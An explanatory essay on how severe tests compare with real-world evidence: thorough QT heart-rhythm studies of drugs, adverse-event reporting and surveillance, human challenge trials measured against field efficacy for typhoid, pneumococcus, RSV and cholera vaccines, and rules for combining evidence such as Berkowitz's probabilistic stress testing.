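The same guideline describes a dedicated trial, the "thorough QT study", which companies typically run early in development on healthy volunteers. *Thorough QT Study on the Effect of Therapeutic and Supratherapeutic Dosing* (Mercuri, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports one for givinostat, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The drug's manufacturer paid for the study. Thirty-one volunteers took part, and nearly all of them received four treatments in random order, a week apart. The researchers recorded ECGs at 15 time points over the 36 hours after each dose, then calculated how much more the corrected interval lengthened than it did on placebo.

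| Treatment | Purpose | Largest average effect, milliseconds | Hours after the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Comparison | – | – |
| Givinostat, 100 mg | Therapeutic dose | 5.5 | 5 |
| Givinostat, 300 mg | Supratherapeutic dose | 13.6 | 5 |
| Moxifloxacin, 400 mg | Positive control | 14.8 | 2.5 |

Under the ICH criterion, a study is negative if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest average effect is below 10 milliseconds. ICH chose this threshold to give reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with effects that small do not appear to cause torsades. The upper limit for the 100 mg dose of givinostat was 9.0 milliseconds, so the result was negative. The 300 mg dose clearly exceeded the threshold.

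The criterion is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a large effect. The upper limit for the 100 mg dose was 3.5 milliseconds above the estimate, so with the same precision, a drug passes only if its measured effect is below 6.5 milliseconds. A drug with a true effect of 10 milliseconds would have a 5% chance of passing. If the true effect were 5 milliseconds, the drug would have about a 24% chance of failing at a single time point, and a higher chance when researchers check 15 time points.

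A negative result means little if the study couldn't have detected an effect. Researchers can check for this with moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval by 8 to 16 milliseconds after a single dose. *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets two conditions for such a positive control. Its measured effect must be clearly above zero, and the study must be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. One way to meet the second condition is to show that the lower confidence limit for the control's effect is above 5 milliseconds. In the givinostat study, that limit was 12.8 milliseconds.

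But a study that detects a large effect could still miss a small one. If the control's effect is too large, FDA suggests looking at times before or after its peak, when the effect is closer to 5 milliseconds. The size and timing of the control's effect should also be similar to those in earlier studies. A much weaker effect than usual would suggest that the study underestimates the new drug's effect too.

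After a positive result, the company must usually monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials, although the result does not show that the drug causes torsades. FDA's examples show that the amount of monitoring depends on the size of the effect and on which patients are likely to experience it.

| Average effect in the thorough QT study | Who is likely to reach the high-dose level | ECG monitoring in later trials |
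|---|---|---|
| Negative at the therapeutic dose, 10 to 20 milliseconds at the high dose | Almost nobody | Routine |
| The same | An identifiable group | Intensive for that group |
| The same | Patients whom doctors can't identify in advance | Intensive for all patients in the final trials |
| Positive at the therapeutic dose, but below 20 milliseconds | – | Intensive for all patients in the final trials |
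| Above 20 milliseconds at the therapeutic dose | – | Intensive for all patients in the middle and final trials |

The first three rows have the same stress result and differ only in how often high exposure occurs. Intensive monitoring means taking ECGs from every patient before and during treatment. Researchers look for individuals whose interval exceeds 500 milliseconds or grows by more than 60 milliseconds, instead of concentrating on the average.

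### Why volunteers get more than the recommended dose

Two patients who take the same dose can have very different amounts of the drug in their blood. One may have failing kidneys or a liver that breaks the drug down slowly, or may take another medicine that blocks the enzyme responsible. FDA defines "high clinical exposure" as the peak concentration at the maximum recommended dose when whichever of these factors raises it most is present. A supratherapeutic dose has to produce a higher concentration than that. In the givinostat study, tripling the dose from 100 to 300 mg raised the peak concentration about fourfold.

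Testing a drug only at its normal dose can miss a risk to heart rhythm, as the antihistamine terfenadine shows. Taken alone, it lengthened the QT interval by only 6 milliseconds, according to a review by Roden summarized in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. If a trial as precise as the givinostat study had measured 6 milliseconds, the upper limit would have been 9.5 milliseconds and terfenadine would have passed.

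*QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* dates the first recognized case of torsades with terfenadine to 1989. FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* describes a case, published in 1990, of a 39-year-old woman who had taken the antifungal drug ketoconazole along with a normal dose of terfenadine. She fainted repeatedly and had torsades, and her corrected QT interval was 655 milliseconds.

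The liver normally turns terfenadine into a harmless active product, fexofenadine, before much of the original drug reaches the heart. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how companies predict human doses, explains that ketoconazole, the antibiotic erythromycin and substances in grapefruit juice block the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. In an experiment summarized in NEJM, a medical journal, six healthy volunteers took terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole. All six had unconverted terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval, and four had to stop the ketoconazole within a week.

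An average over ordinary patients would barely have shown the problem. Suppose that terfenadine lengthens the interval by 6 milliseconds in most patients, but by 86 in the one patient in 200 who also takes a blocking drug. The average over all patients would be 6.4 milliseconds. ICH therefore advises companies to test the drug at substantial multiples of the highest expected exposure if volunteers can tolerate it, and otherwise to block the drug's breakdown as completely as possible.

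A high dose of one drug can't reproduce every interaction, though. Some combinations affect the heart because both drugs lengthen the QT interval, even though neither drug's concentration rises much. Such combinations are common. In an American study of 1.1 million patients that Wiśniowska and colleagues cite, 9.4% took two QT-prolonging drugs together. They also describe an experiment in which a low dose of quinidine and the beta blocker propranolol together lengthened the interval by up to 29 milliseconds, although neither drug alone delayed the heart's resetting.

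### Models and laboratory data in place of a trial

A company can sometimes avoid a separate thorough QT study by measuring drug concentrations and ECGs in its early dose-finding trials. Analysts fit a curve of QT interval against concentration and use it to predict the effect at high clinical exposure. If the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for that effect (the same limit as in the one-sided 95% test) is below 10 milliseconds, the company doesn't need extra heart monitoring later. Because the curve is fitted to data from every dose and time point, a small trial can give a fairly precise estimate.

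The curve can also be wrong. For givinostat, Mercuri and colleagues had planned to use a straight line:

Predicted effect = 3.73 + 0.012 × concentration

Concentrations are in nanograms per millilitre. The line fitted poorly, so they switched to a curve that levels off:

Predicted effect = 0.08 + 8.45 × concentration / (41 + concentration)

At a concentration of 410, the average peak after the 300 mg dose, the line predicts an effect of about 8.7 milliseconds and the curve about 7.8. The measured effect peaked at 13.6 milliseconds. Both models tie the effect to the concentration at the same moment, but the concentration peaked after about two hours and the effect after five, when much of the drug had left the blood.

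Mercuri and colleagues conclude from the curve that they can exclude an effect above 10 milliseconds at every concentration in the study. This is hard to accept because the average effect of the higher dose stayed at or slightly above 10 milliseconds until 24 hours after the dose. FDA warns about delayed effects of this kind, which can occur when a drug changes how heart cells make or transport proteins. It also wants companies to specify their models in advance, since different models can give conflicting answers from the same data. The direct measurements better support the paper's other conclusion, that the therapeutic dose is not expected to pose a risk.

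In 2015, ICH accepted concentration models as a main basis for decisions. Companies could leave out the positive control if they tested a high enough multiple of high clinical exposure, commonly twice. The reasoning is that an effect too small to detect at the normal level should become visible at double the concentration. Many companies couldn't reach that exposure because the dose made volunteers ill or because volunteers' bodies absorbed no more of the drug. In slides about the 2022 guidance, FDA estimated that about a third of QT studies used this approach and that only about 40% of those reached twice the high clinical exposure.

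Under the 2022 guidance, a company that has reached high clinical exposure but has a good reason for not doubling it can instead use laboratory and animal data as supporting evidence. *The New S7B/E14 Question and Answer Draft Guidance for Industry* (Darpo and Ferber, 2021) describes the arrangement as fewer thorough QT studies in return for standardized laboratory work.

The main laboratory test measures whether the drug blocks the hERG channel, through which potassium leaves heart cells as they reset. Its result is a safety margin:

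Safety margin = concentration that blocks half the current / unbound concentration at high clinical exposure

Only the unbound drug counts, because drug attached to proteins in the blood can't reach the channel. If a drug blocks half the current at 3,000 units and patients have at most 1,000 units in their blood, of which 5% is unbound, the margin is 3,000/50, or 60. The company compares this with the margins of drugs whose torsades risk is already known. It must also show that the drug doesn't lengthen the QT interval in animals.

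Givinostat is a reason not to rely on the hERG channel test alone. The high dose lengthened the QT interval substantially, even though peak concentrations in patients were roughly 90 to 140 times lower than the concentration that blocks half the hERG current, according to the manufacturer's unpublished data. The guidance still requires animal results and human data at high clinical exposure, either of which might reveal an effect that the channel test misses.

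ICH revised the guidance in August 2026, and FDA published the new version in October. Companies may now replace the channel test or the animal study with another method if they first show it is good enough for the purpose. Antibodies and other large proteins that can't reach the channel's binding sites no longer need either test.

### How well the interval predicts the arrhythmia

A longer QT interval does not always mean a higher risk of torsades. According to Roden's review, amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often lengthens the interval beyond 500 milliseconds but rarely causes torsades, while terfenadine added 6 milliseconds at normal doses and left the market because of torsades. The contrast is partly due to the terfenadine figure being an average for patients without a drug interaction, since the worst cases involved very long intervals. Amiodarone is stronger evidence because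 its patients do have long intervals and still rarely develop torsades.

The heart's other channels probably explain this. Blocking the outward flow of potassium delays resetting, but a drug that also blocks the inward flow of calcium or sodium can offset some of the danger. Verapamil, a blood pressure drug, blocks both hERG and calcium channels and is not known to cause torsades, yet a company that rejected every drug that blocks hERG would reject it. Wiśniowska and colleagues describe an experiment in which verapamil shortened the interval by about 10 milliseconds in people after quinidine had lengthened it.

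Nobody knows how many useful drugs companies have abandoned for this reason. Wiśniowska and colleagues call cardiovascular toxicity one of the leading causes of failure in drug development, but cardiovascular toxicity also includes problems other than rhythm, such as direct damage to heart muscle. Companies rarely give an abandoned drug to enough patients to learn whether it would have caused torsades. The false positives that researchers can study are therefore mostly drugs like amiodarone and verapamil, which doctors were using before the modern tests existed.

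Regulators have tried to reduce the harm from such errors without giving up the test. Under FDA's guidance, a drug with an upper limit of 10 milliseconds or more may still count as low risk if the company couldn't run a normal QT study and the rest of the evidence is reassuring. The agency also states that a thorough QT study is meant to determine whether to collect more data, not to measure patients' risk of torsades. Used that way, a false alarm leads to some extra ECGs, but it does much more harm if investors or managers treat a positive result as a reason to drop the drug.

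### Reports from doctors and patients

After approval, many more people take a drug, including the old and sick patients whom the trials left out. Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report suspected harm to the regulator, a practice called spontaneous reporting. Such reports revealed the danger of terfenadine. They can also uncover drug interactions that no trial tested, because nobody has to think of the combination in advance. *Torsade de pointes and systemic azole antifungal agents* examined 20 years of reports to the World Health Organization about drugs in ketoconazole's family, and found that most torsades cases involved another suspected or interacting drug.

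A report doesn't establish that the drug caused the harm, and many events are never reported. Drug Topics, a pharmacists' magazine, reported that the manufacturer of the heartburn drug cisapride had collected reports of at least 80 deaths from its effect on the QT interval, while some experts thought the true number could be in the thousands. Raymond Woosley, a pharmacologist at Georgetown University, said that doctors often don't recognize or report the condition. Eighty reports would mean 1,600 deaths if doctors reported one in 20, and 8,000 if they reported one in 100.

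The share of adverse events that gets reported also changes over time. The FDA notes that publicity and how long a drug has been on the market can both affect reporting, and that a consumer and a company sometimes both report the same event. The reports also don't include the number of people who took the drug without harm.

FDA recently rebuilt its reporting system, but these limits remain. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, after a pilot that began in September 2025, according to Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects*. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. FDA said the new system would publish reports in real time instead of quarterly and cover all the products it regulates by the end of May. Faster publication may help researchers notice a problem sooner, but the agency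 still warns that they can't use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs.

A new database also can't supply information that companies leave out. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study which found that the FDA had allowed some device makers to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. The researchers estimated that at least 12,000 adverse events went uncounted as a result. The study covered devices, and the number for drugs could be higher or lower.

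### What a reporting ratio measures

Researchers can still compare reports with one another. Suppose that a database contains 1,000 reports about one drug, 20 of which mention torsades, and 99,000 reports about all other drugs, 100 of which mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(20 / 1,000) / (100 / 99,000) = 2% / 0.101% ≈ 20

If torsades made up the same share of this drug's reports as of the other drugs' reports, we would expect about one torsades report instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 12 to 32, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. A disproportion like this is called a signal, which is a reason to investigate whether the drug causes torsades.

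It is not an incidence. The next table keeps the 20 reports and assumes that the drug caused every case.

| Patients who took the drug | Share of cases reported | True number of cases | Incidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 20 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million | 10% | 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 million | 100% | 20 | 1 in 500,000 |

The incidence varies a thousandfold while the ratio stays at about 20. The ratio also doesn't mean that the drug makes torsades 20 times as likely, because it depends on the other 980 reports too. If the same drug also caused nausea and patients sent in 1,000 more reports about that, the ratio would fall to about 10 even though the drug's effect on the heart hadn't changed. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to report 20 more old cases of torsades, the ratio would rise from 20 to about 39. In its disclaimer, quoted in the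 Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, FDA also warns against using the reports alone to compare event rates between products.

### Records that include the unharmed

To calculate a rate, researchers need records of everyone who took the drug. FDA's Sentinel system searches the insurance claims and medical records of many millions of people for specified events, whether or not anyone suspected a drug of causing them. This is called active surveillance. Researchers identify the people who started a drug, count the events among them, and add up the time they spent taking it.

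Reports of serious bleeding gave the wrong impression of whether users of the blood thinner dabigatran bled more often than users of the older alternative, warfarin. FDA received many such reports about dabigatran after approving it in 2010. Doctors already knew that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it. FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare new users of the two drugs and found 1.6 hospital stays for stomach or intestinal bleeding per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin, or about 0.6% and 1.3% a year.

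Even with a denominator, comparing rates can mislead if the two groups of patients differ. That first analysis didn't adjust for age or other illnesses. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients did, and found about 28% more major stomach and intestinal bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, but fewer strokes and deaths.

Torsades is harder to count than bleeding. At a risk of one in 10,000, a million patients would produce about 100 cases, and the 95% confidence interval would still run from about 81 to 122. The system also finds only cases that doctors recorded. A patient who dies at home without an ECG may appear in the records as a sudden death, with nothing to show whether the drug caused it.

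## Human challenge trials compared with field efficacy

Doctors can't ethically induce torsades in healthy volunteers, but they can give them certain infections that antibiotics cure or that healthy adults usually recover from unaided. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers, deliberately expose them to the germ and count how many fall ill. The trial is a stress test in which every volunteer receives a dose the researchers chose. Field efficacy is the proportional reduction in disease among vaccinated people in everyday life, where exposure happens naturally and many people never encounter the germ.

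*The use of controlled human infection models to identify correlates of protection* (McCann, Paganotti Vicentine and colleagues, 2024) traces human challenge trials to 1896, when the army doctor Almroth Wright vaccinated an officer against typhoid and then gave him live typhoid bacteria. The officer stayed well, but one success rules out only a failure rate above 95%. The University of Maryland later challenged more than 1,800 volunteers with typhoid, and the University of Oxford has challenged about 350 since 2009. Typhoid allows an unusually good comparison with field efficacy because researchers have tested the same vaccine in a challenge trial and three large field trials.

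### From screening to treatment

The vaccine, Typbar-TCV, joins sugar from the typhoid bacterium's outer capsule to a tetanus protein, which makes it work in young children. Jin, Gibani and colleagues (2017) report the Oxford challenge trial in *Efficacy and immunogenicity of a Vi-tetanus toxoid conjugate vaccine*. The team screened 207 people and enrolled 112 healthy adults who had never had typhoid, been vaccinated against it or lived for long where it is common. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to receive the conjugate vaccine, an older vaccine made from the capsule sugar alone, or a meningitis vaccine as a control. Neither the volunteers nor the investigators knew who had received which.

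About a month later, 104 volunteers drank bicarbonate to neutralize their stomach acid and then swallowed 10,000 to 50,000 bacteria of a known strain. They gave blood at the clinic every day for two weeks. The researchers diagnosed typhoid if a volunteer had a temperature of at least 38°C for 12 hours, or if blood taken more than 72 hours after the challenge contained the bacteria. Anyone diagnosed began a two-week course of antibiotics, and everyone else received antibiotics on day 14.

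Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine lowers the attack rate, the share of people who become cases:

Efficacy = 1 − (attack rate in the vaccinated group / attack rate in the control group)

Typhoid developed in 24 of 31 controls (77.4%) and 13 of 37 people given the conjugate vaccine (35.1%). The conjugate vaccine's efficacy was therefore 1 − 35.1/77.4, or 54.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.8% to 71.8%. The older vaccine's efficacy was 52.0%.

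Efficacy is a ratio, so it doesn't show how common the disease is. The challenge trial had 50 cases among 103 volunteers in two weeks. *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine in Nepal* (Shakya, Voysey and colleagues, 2021) reports a field trial with 75 cases among 20,019 children in two years. Children without the typhoid vaccine had only 342 cases per 100,000 a year.

### Limits on the risk

An independent ethics committee and Britain's medicines regulator approved the Oxford trial in advance. A separate safety committee, which could see who had received which vaccine, oversaw it.

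*Using a Human Challenge Model of Infection to Measure Vaccine Efficacy* (Darton, Jones and colleagues, 2016) describes the precautions in an earlier Oxford trial. The team turned away people who handled food at work or had contact with young children or vulnerable adults, whom they might infect. Volunteers could reach a study doctor at any hour, and the team informed their family doctors and close contacts. After treatment, each volunteer's stools were tested at least twice to confirm that the bacteria had gone. Of the 91 volunteers who completed the challenge, eight met the trial's definition of severe infection, six because of a laboratory result and two because of a temperature of at least 40°C. None had dangerously low blood pressure, confusion or intestinal bleeding.

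Some risk to volunteers remains. *Immune Responses to Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccines* reports two cases of heart inflammation without symptoms, probably caused by the virus, in a challenge with respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. Even if none of Oxford's 350 or so typhoid volunteers had suffered lasting harm, the rule of three would exclude only a risk above about 0.9%.

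Doctors in a typhoid challenge trial treat the disease as soon as they diagnose it, so the trial can't show whether a vaccine prevents deaths or severe complications.

### Why the typhoid field trials found more protection

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of typhoid conjugate vaccine*, report the final results from Malawi and cite those from Bangladesh.

| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Efficacy | Confidence interval |
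|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford challenge | Healthy adults | 2 weeks | 54.6% | 26.8–71.8% |
| Nepal | Children under 16 | 2 years | 79.0% | 61.9–88.5% |
| Malawi | Children up to 12 | 4.3 years | 78.3% | 66.3–86.1% |
| Bangladesh | Children up to 15 | 18 months | 85% | 76–91% (a 97.5% interval) |

The Bangladeshi figure isn't strictly comparable. *Typhoid Conjugate Vaccines* notes that the trial was cluster-randomized, meaning researchers assigned whole groups of people to a vaccine. So its result can include some benefit from having vaccinated neighbours.

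Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a difference this large would arise only about 3% of the time if the vaccine worked equally well in Oxford and Malawi. Fading protection can't explain it, because fading would have lowered efficacy more in the field trials, which followed children for years, than in the Oxford trial, which tested the vaccine after a month.

The Oxford definition of the endpoint included people who had bacteria in their blood but no fever. Many of them would never have visited a clinic, so a field trial would have missed them. The results differ under stricter definitions.

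| What counts as a case | Controls (of 31) | Conjugate vaccine (of 37) | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever of 37.5°C or more | 20 | 13 | 46% |
| The trial's own definition | 24 | 13 | 55% |
| Fever of 38°C or more | 17 | 6 | 70% |
| Fever of 38.5°C or more | 14 | 4 | 76% |
| Fever of 38°C or more, then bacteria in the blood | 13 | 2 | 87% |

Jin and colleagues published only the efficacy for the last definition, not the case counts, but only one set of counts fits that figure. The 87% is based on only 15 cases, and one more among the vaccinated would have lowered it to 81%. The researchers also chose this definition after seeing the data. Under the same definition, the older vaccine's efficacy stayed at 52%, although field trials had found about 69% in the first year.

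In the Nepal trial, efficacy was 86.7% against typhoid that the trial's own clinics detected after at least three days of fever. It was about 59% against typhoid detected after a shorter fever, with seven cases in the vaccinated group and 17 in the control group. The lower figure is close to the Oxford figure and separately supports the endpoint explanation, though with so few cases the difference between the two Nepal figures could be due to chance.

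Jin and colleagues suspect that the Oxford dose overwhelmed some people's immunity. Suppose that each swallowed bacterium has the same small, independent chance of starting an infection, and that the vaccine cuts this chance by 80%. Where exposure is light, the vaccine would prevent 80% of cases. At a dose that infects 77% of unvaccinated people, it would prevent 67%. At ten times that dose it would prevent only 5%, because almost every vaccinated person would swallow at least one bacterium that starts an infection.

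Researchers at Maryland saw something similar in the 1960s, when two vaccines made from killed typhoid bacteria gave no protection against a dose of a million bacteria but 67% protection against 100,000. This is direct evidence that the dose of bacteria matters, but it doesn't come from the conjugate vaccine. McCann and colleagues' list of typhoid challenge trials includes no test of that vaccine against a lower dose of bacteria.

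Children in Nepal and Malawi may already have been exposed to typhoid, so the vaccine might strengthen an existing immune response instead of starting one. Darton and colleagues found that volunteers with ten times as much antibody against the capsule before vaccination had a 71% lower rate of typhoid after the challenge. If exposure also improved the response to the vaccine, older children should benefit more. In Nepal, efficacy was 87.5% from the age of five and 64.9% between two and five, although the difference wasn't statistically clear. In Malawi, efficacy was almost identical in similar age groups, at about 80%.

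A more direct test would be to challenge vaccinated adults who live where typhoid is common. Researchers have done this for another infection, pneumococcus.

### Moving a challenge to Malawi

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that often lives harmlessly in the nose (known as carriage) but can cause pneumonia and meningitis. In Malawi, a childhood vaccine called PCV13 has greatly reduced severe disease, yet many vaccinated children still carry the types of pneumococcus it targets. In a challenge trial in Liverpool, the vaccine lowered the risk of carriage by 78%. Dula, Morton and colleagues repeated the trial in Blantyre with 204 healthy adults, using the same strain and nearly the same methods (*Effect of 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine on experimental carriage of Streptococcus pneumoniae*, 2023). They excluded people with HIV and others at higher risk of severe disease.

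The bacteria established themselves in 10 of 98 vaccinated volunteers and 30 of 106 placebo recipients. After adjustment for dose, efficacy was 62.4% (interval 27.7% to 80.4%). It was 69.1% in people who weren't already carrying another type of pneumococcus and 51.7% in those who were. Natural carriage was much more common than in Liverpool, which might explain the vaccine's lower efficacy. The Malawi Liverpool Wellcome Research Programme's *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine efficacy studied by Controlled Human Infection Model (PCV13-CHIM)* also links existing carriage, particularly of one type, to lower efficacy.

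But the gap between 62% and 78% isn't firmly established. If the vaccine worked equally well in both places, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

Kudowa, Tembo and colleagues (2026) combined the two trials in *Pooled analysis of PCV13 efficacy from controlled human infection trials* and reported a 76% reduction in carriage. That figure is for men, because their model estimates the effect separately for each sex. The raw counts for both sexes together give a reduction of about 70%. Before vaccination, the Malawian volunteers had about three times as much antibody as the British ones, probably from repeated natural exposure. So previous exposure can raise antibody levels without making a vaccine look more effective, contrary to what one might have expected from typhoid.

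The Malawi trial used three doses, so it also tested the dose explanation. Efficacy was about 38% at 80,000 bacteria per nostril and 74% at 160,000, whereas it would have fallen if larger doses overwhelmed the vaccine. At 20,000, only two people became carriers. The evidence is weak because there were so few carriers at each dose, and bacteria in the nose may behave differently from bacteria in the gut.

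### An RSV vaccine that missed its target

MVA-BN-RSV, a vaccine from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, did well enough in a challenge trial to advance to a large field trial, where it failed. The challenge trial involved 74 adults aged 18 to 50 in London. Its efficacy estimates ranged from 10% to 89% depending on how the researchers defined infection (*The road to approved vaccines for respiratory syncytial virus*), a range compatible with almost any field result.

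The field trial enrolled people aged 60 or over. Efficacy against lung disease with at least three symptoms was 42.9%, but the interval ran from −16.1% to 71.9%, so the trial couldn't rule out that the vaccine did nothing. *Vaccine Development for Human Pneumoviruses* reports that the vaccine missed this primary endpoint and the company stopped developing it. Against disease with at least two symptoms, efficacy was 59.0%, with an interval from 34.7% to 74.3%. The vaccine therefore probably gave some protection, though less than the best challenge figure suggested.

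*Analyzing Differences in Viral Dynamics Between Vaccinated and Unvaccinated RSV Patients* takes the wide confidence intervals to mean that the vaccine protects some people well and others hardly at all. That may be true, but a confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average effect, not how much the effect differs between people.

Age is a plausible reason for the disappointing result, since older people often respond less well to vaccines. The trials also measured different outcomes, infection in the challenge trial and lung disease in the field trial. Neither trial can separate the two explanations.

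### Licensing a cholera vaccine from challenge results

Cholera outbreaks are hard to predict, so a field trial may end with too few cases to judge a vaccine, as *Antibody-Based Correlates of Protection against Cholera* explains. The evidence for the efficacy of Vaxchora, a weakened live vaccine, came mainly from human challenge trials. In 2017, it was the only cholera vaccine licensed in the United States, according to that year's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. Its efficacy in challenge trials was about 90% ten days after vaccination and 80% after three months.

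The volunteers were aged 18 to 45, so the challenge didn't show how well the vaccine protects children. Later studies measured antibodies instead. According to *Cholera Vaccine* (2022), these rose at least fourfold in more than 93% of recipients, both adults and children aged two and over. Nobody had directly measured efficacy in children, so their expected protection depended on the assumption that similar antibody responses mean similar protection.

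The American committee recommends Vaxchora for travellers to places with active cholera. Most of these travellers, like the challenge volunteers, have never been exposed to the disease, but residents of places where it is common may have been. *Geographic disparities impacting oral vaccine performance* describes a large trial of an earlier version of the vaccine in Jakarta, which found no significant protection over four years. American challenge trials of vaccines based on the same strain had found 80% to 95% protection. In Jakarta, 86% of people with little cholera antibody at the start responded to the vaccine, but only 42% of those with high levels did. *Cholera* offers another possible explanation, that so many people received the vaccine that it indirectly protected the comparison group. An analysis after an outbreak in Micronesia, where cholera was not established, found 79% effectiveness,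 though people there hadn't received the vaccine at random.

Field results can also disagree with each other. *Oral Cholera Vaccine Efficacy and Effectiveness* (Song, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reviews two trials of a killed cholera vaccine in Peru. Efficacy was 86% among military recruits but −4% in a community near Lima during its first cholera season, though critics thought the second trial had counted cases badly. A single challenge result could not have matched both.

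### Choosing between vaccines

Challenge trials have been most useful for finding large differences between versions of a vaccine. Maryland researchers found that Ty21a, a live typhoid vaccine, gave 87% protection when its bacteria were grown with the sugar galactose and none when they were grown without it. Another live vaccine protected 66% to 72% of people when fresh, but neither of two freeze-dried versions worked. The dose in such comparisons doesn't have to be realistic, as long as it isn't high enough to overwhelm every version.

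Small differences are much harder to detect. If two typhoid vaccines had true efficacies of 55% and 74% in the Oxford challenge, researchers with 35 volunteers in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 30% of the time. The similar results for the conjugate vaccine and the older one in 2017 therefore didn't show that they were equally effective, and Jin and colleagues hadn't designed the trial to compare them.

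A challenge trial's ranking of vaccines may also hold only for a while. Song and colleagues describe an early challenge trial of two killed cholera vaccines, with about ten vaccinated people in each group. The vaccine with an extra protein had an efficacy of 64%, and the other 56%. In the field trial in Bangladesh, the vaccine with the protein again did better after six months, with 85% against 58%, although it contained only a fifth as much of the protein as in the challenge trial. After three years, both had an efficacy of about 50%.

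A poor challenge result is a reason to doubt a vaccine, but not always to abandon it. Darton and colleagues tested M01ZH09, a new single-dose typhoid vaccine, against a placebo. Its efficacy was 13% (interval −29% to 41%), so a strong effect in that challenge was very unlikely. They also tested Ty21a, which was already on the market, and found an efficacy of 35% (interval −5% to 60%). A company that dropped every vaccine without a significant result would have dropped Ty21a too. Field trials put Ty21a's efficacy at about 50% over two and a half to three years, and a stricter definition of typhoid raised its challenge figure to 80%. Mistaken rejections seldom come to light, as with drugs abandoned after a worrying heart-rhythm study.

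Challenge trials are least reliable when used alone to predict a vaccine's field efficacy. The challenge figure was too low for the typhoid conjugate vaccine and too high for the cholera vaccine in Jakarta, so no single correction would have fixed both. Researchers can make better predictions with other evidence. The Nepal and Malawi teams planned their trials assuming about 75% efficacy, rather than the challenge figure of 55%, and were nearly right. A related conjugate vaccine had already achieved 89% efficacy in Vietnamese children. The World Health Organization's advisers recommended typhoid conjugate vaccines in October 2017, before either trial had reported.

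Analysts may prefer not to combine challenge results with field results, even when the challenge data are good. *Efficacy and Response of R21/Matrix-M in Malaria Vaccine* combines two field trials to estimate an efficacy of 73.5% and leaves challenge studies out of the average.

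## Rules for deciding with both kinds of evidence

The malaria analysts avoided any conflict between challenge and field results by leaving out the challenge results. An organization that wants to use both kinds of evidence needs a rule for combining them, and banks, engineers and drug developers use five such rules.

| Rule | Example | What the user must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
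| Gate: pass the severe test, then judge by rates | Heart-rhythm studies of new drugs | A pass mark that separates safe products from dangerous ones | A dangerous product passes, as terfenadine would have at its normal dose |
| Added buffer | Stress capital buffers for American banks | The loss in the scenario | The scenario omits the real danger, or two requirements cover the same loss |
| Larger of two requirements | A column designed for everyday loads and for a vehicle impact | Both requirements, in the same units | The smaller requirement has no effect |
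| Conversion through a model | Acceleration factors for electronics | How the failure mechanism responds to stress | A different mechanism causes the failures in use |
| Bayesian updating | Failure rates of safety valves | How much weight the earlier estimate deserves | An overconfident estimate gets too much weight |

The heart-rhythm study is a mild form of gate, since a drug that fails it usually faces closer monitoring, not rejection.

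Adding a buffer and taking the larger requirement can give different results from the same figures. Suppose a model based on past losses requires 7 million of capital, and the bank would lose 3 million in a stress scenario. Adding the two gives 10 million, while taking the larger gives 7 million. If the stress loss doubles to 6 million, the sum rises to 13 million but the larger requirement is still 7 million, so taking the larger gives the bank no reason to reduce its stress loss. The same problem arises with the column. A column that barely meets both requirements is more likely to fail than one that barely meets the everyday requirement but withstands the impact easily, yet both pass.

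Conversion and Bayesian updating both produce a failure rate. The other three rules don't require estimating how often the severe condition occurs. *Stress Testing and Other Risk Management Tools* notes that many stress tests around the world have used labels such as "adverse" and "severely adverse", with little discussion of probabilities.

### The case for giving every scenario a probability

*A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (Berkowitz, 1999) makes the classic objection to this practice. Berkowitz, then at the Federal Reserve Board, argued that stress results without probabilities can't guide decisions, because a sound decision weighs each possible outcome by its likelihood.

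Berkowitz points out that a scenario might bankrupt a company and still be too unlikely to matter. He had heard that some firms generally ignored their stress results for this reason. Rebonato (2017), in *Stress Testing with Bayesian Nets and Related Techniques*, quotes Aragonés, Blanco and Dowd, who ask whether a firm should act on learning that a particular scenario would ruin it, and answer that "we can't say".

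Bank supervisors have a similar difficulty. According to Berkowitz, they can reject a stress test as too mild, but they can't certify one as sound unless they agree with the bank on the probabilities of events that may never have happened.

His solution is to put the scenario inside the bank's ordinary risk model. In each run of a simulation, the computer draws market conditions from the stress scenario with probability p and from the ordinary distribution with probability 1 − p. The bank then has one distribution of losses instead of two separate forecasts, and can compare it with the losses that later occur.

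The result can be very sensitive to p. Suppose ordinary losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 million, and the scenario costs 10 million. The 99th percentile of losses is 2.3 million without the scenario and 3.1 million if p is 0.9%. If p is 1.1%, the percentile jumps to 10 million, because the scenario alone accounts for more than 1% of outcomes. No expert can tell 0.9% from 1.1% for an event like the breakup of a currency. The average loss is less sensitive, rising only from 90,000 to 110,000.

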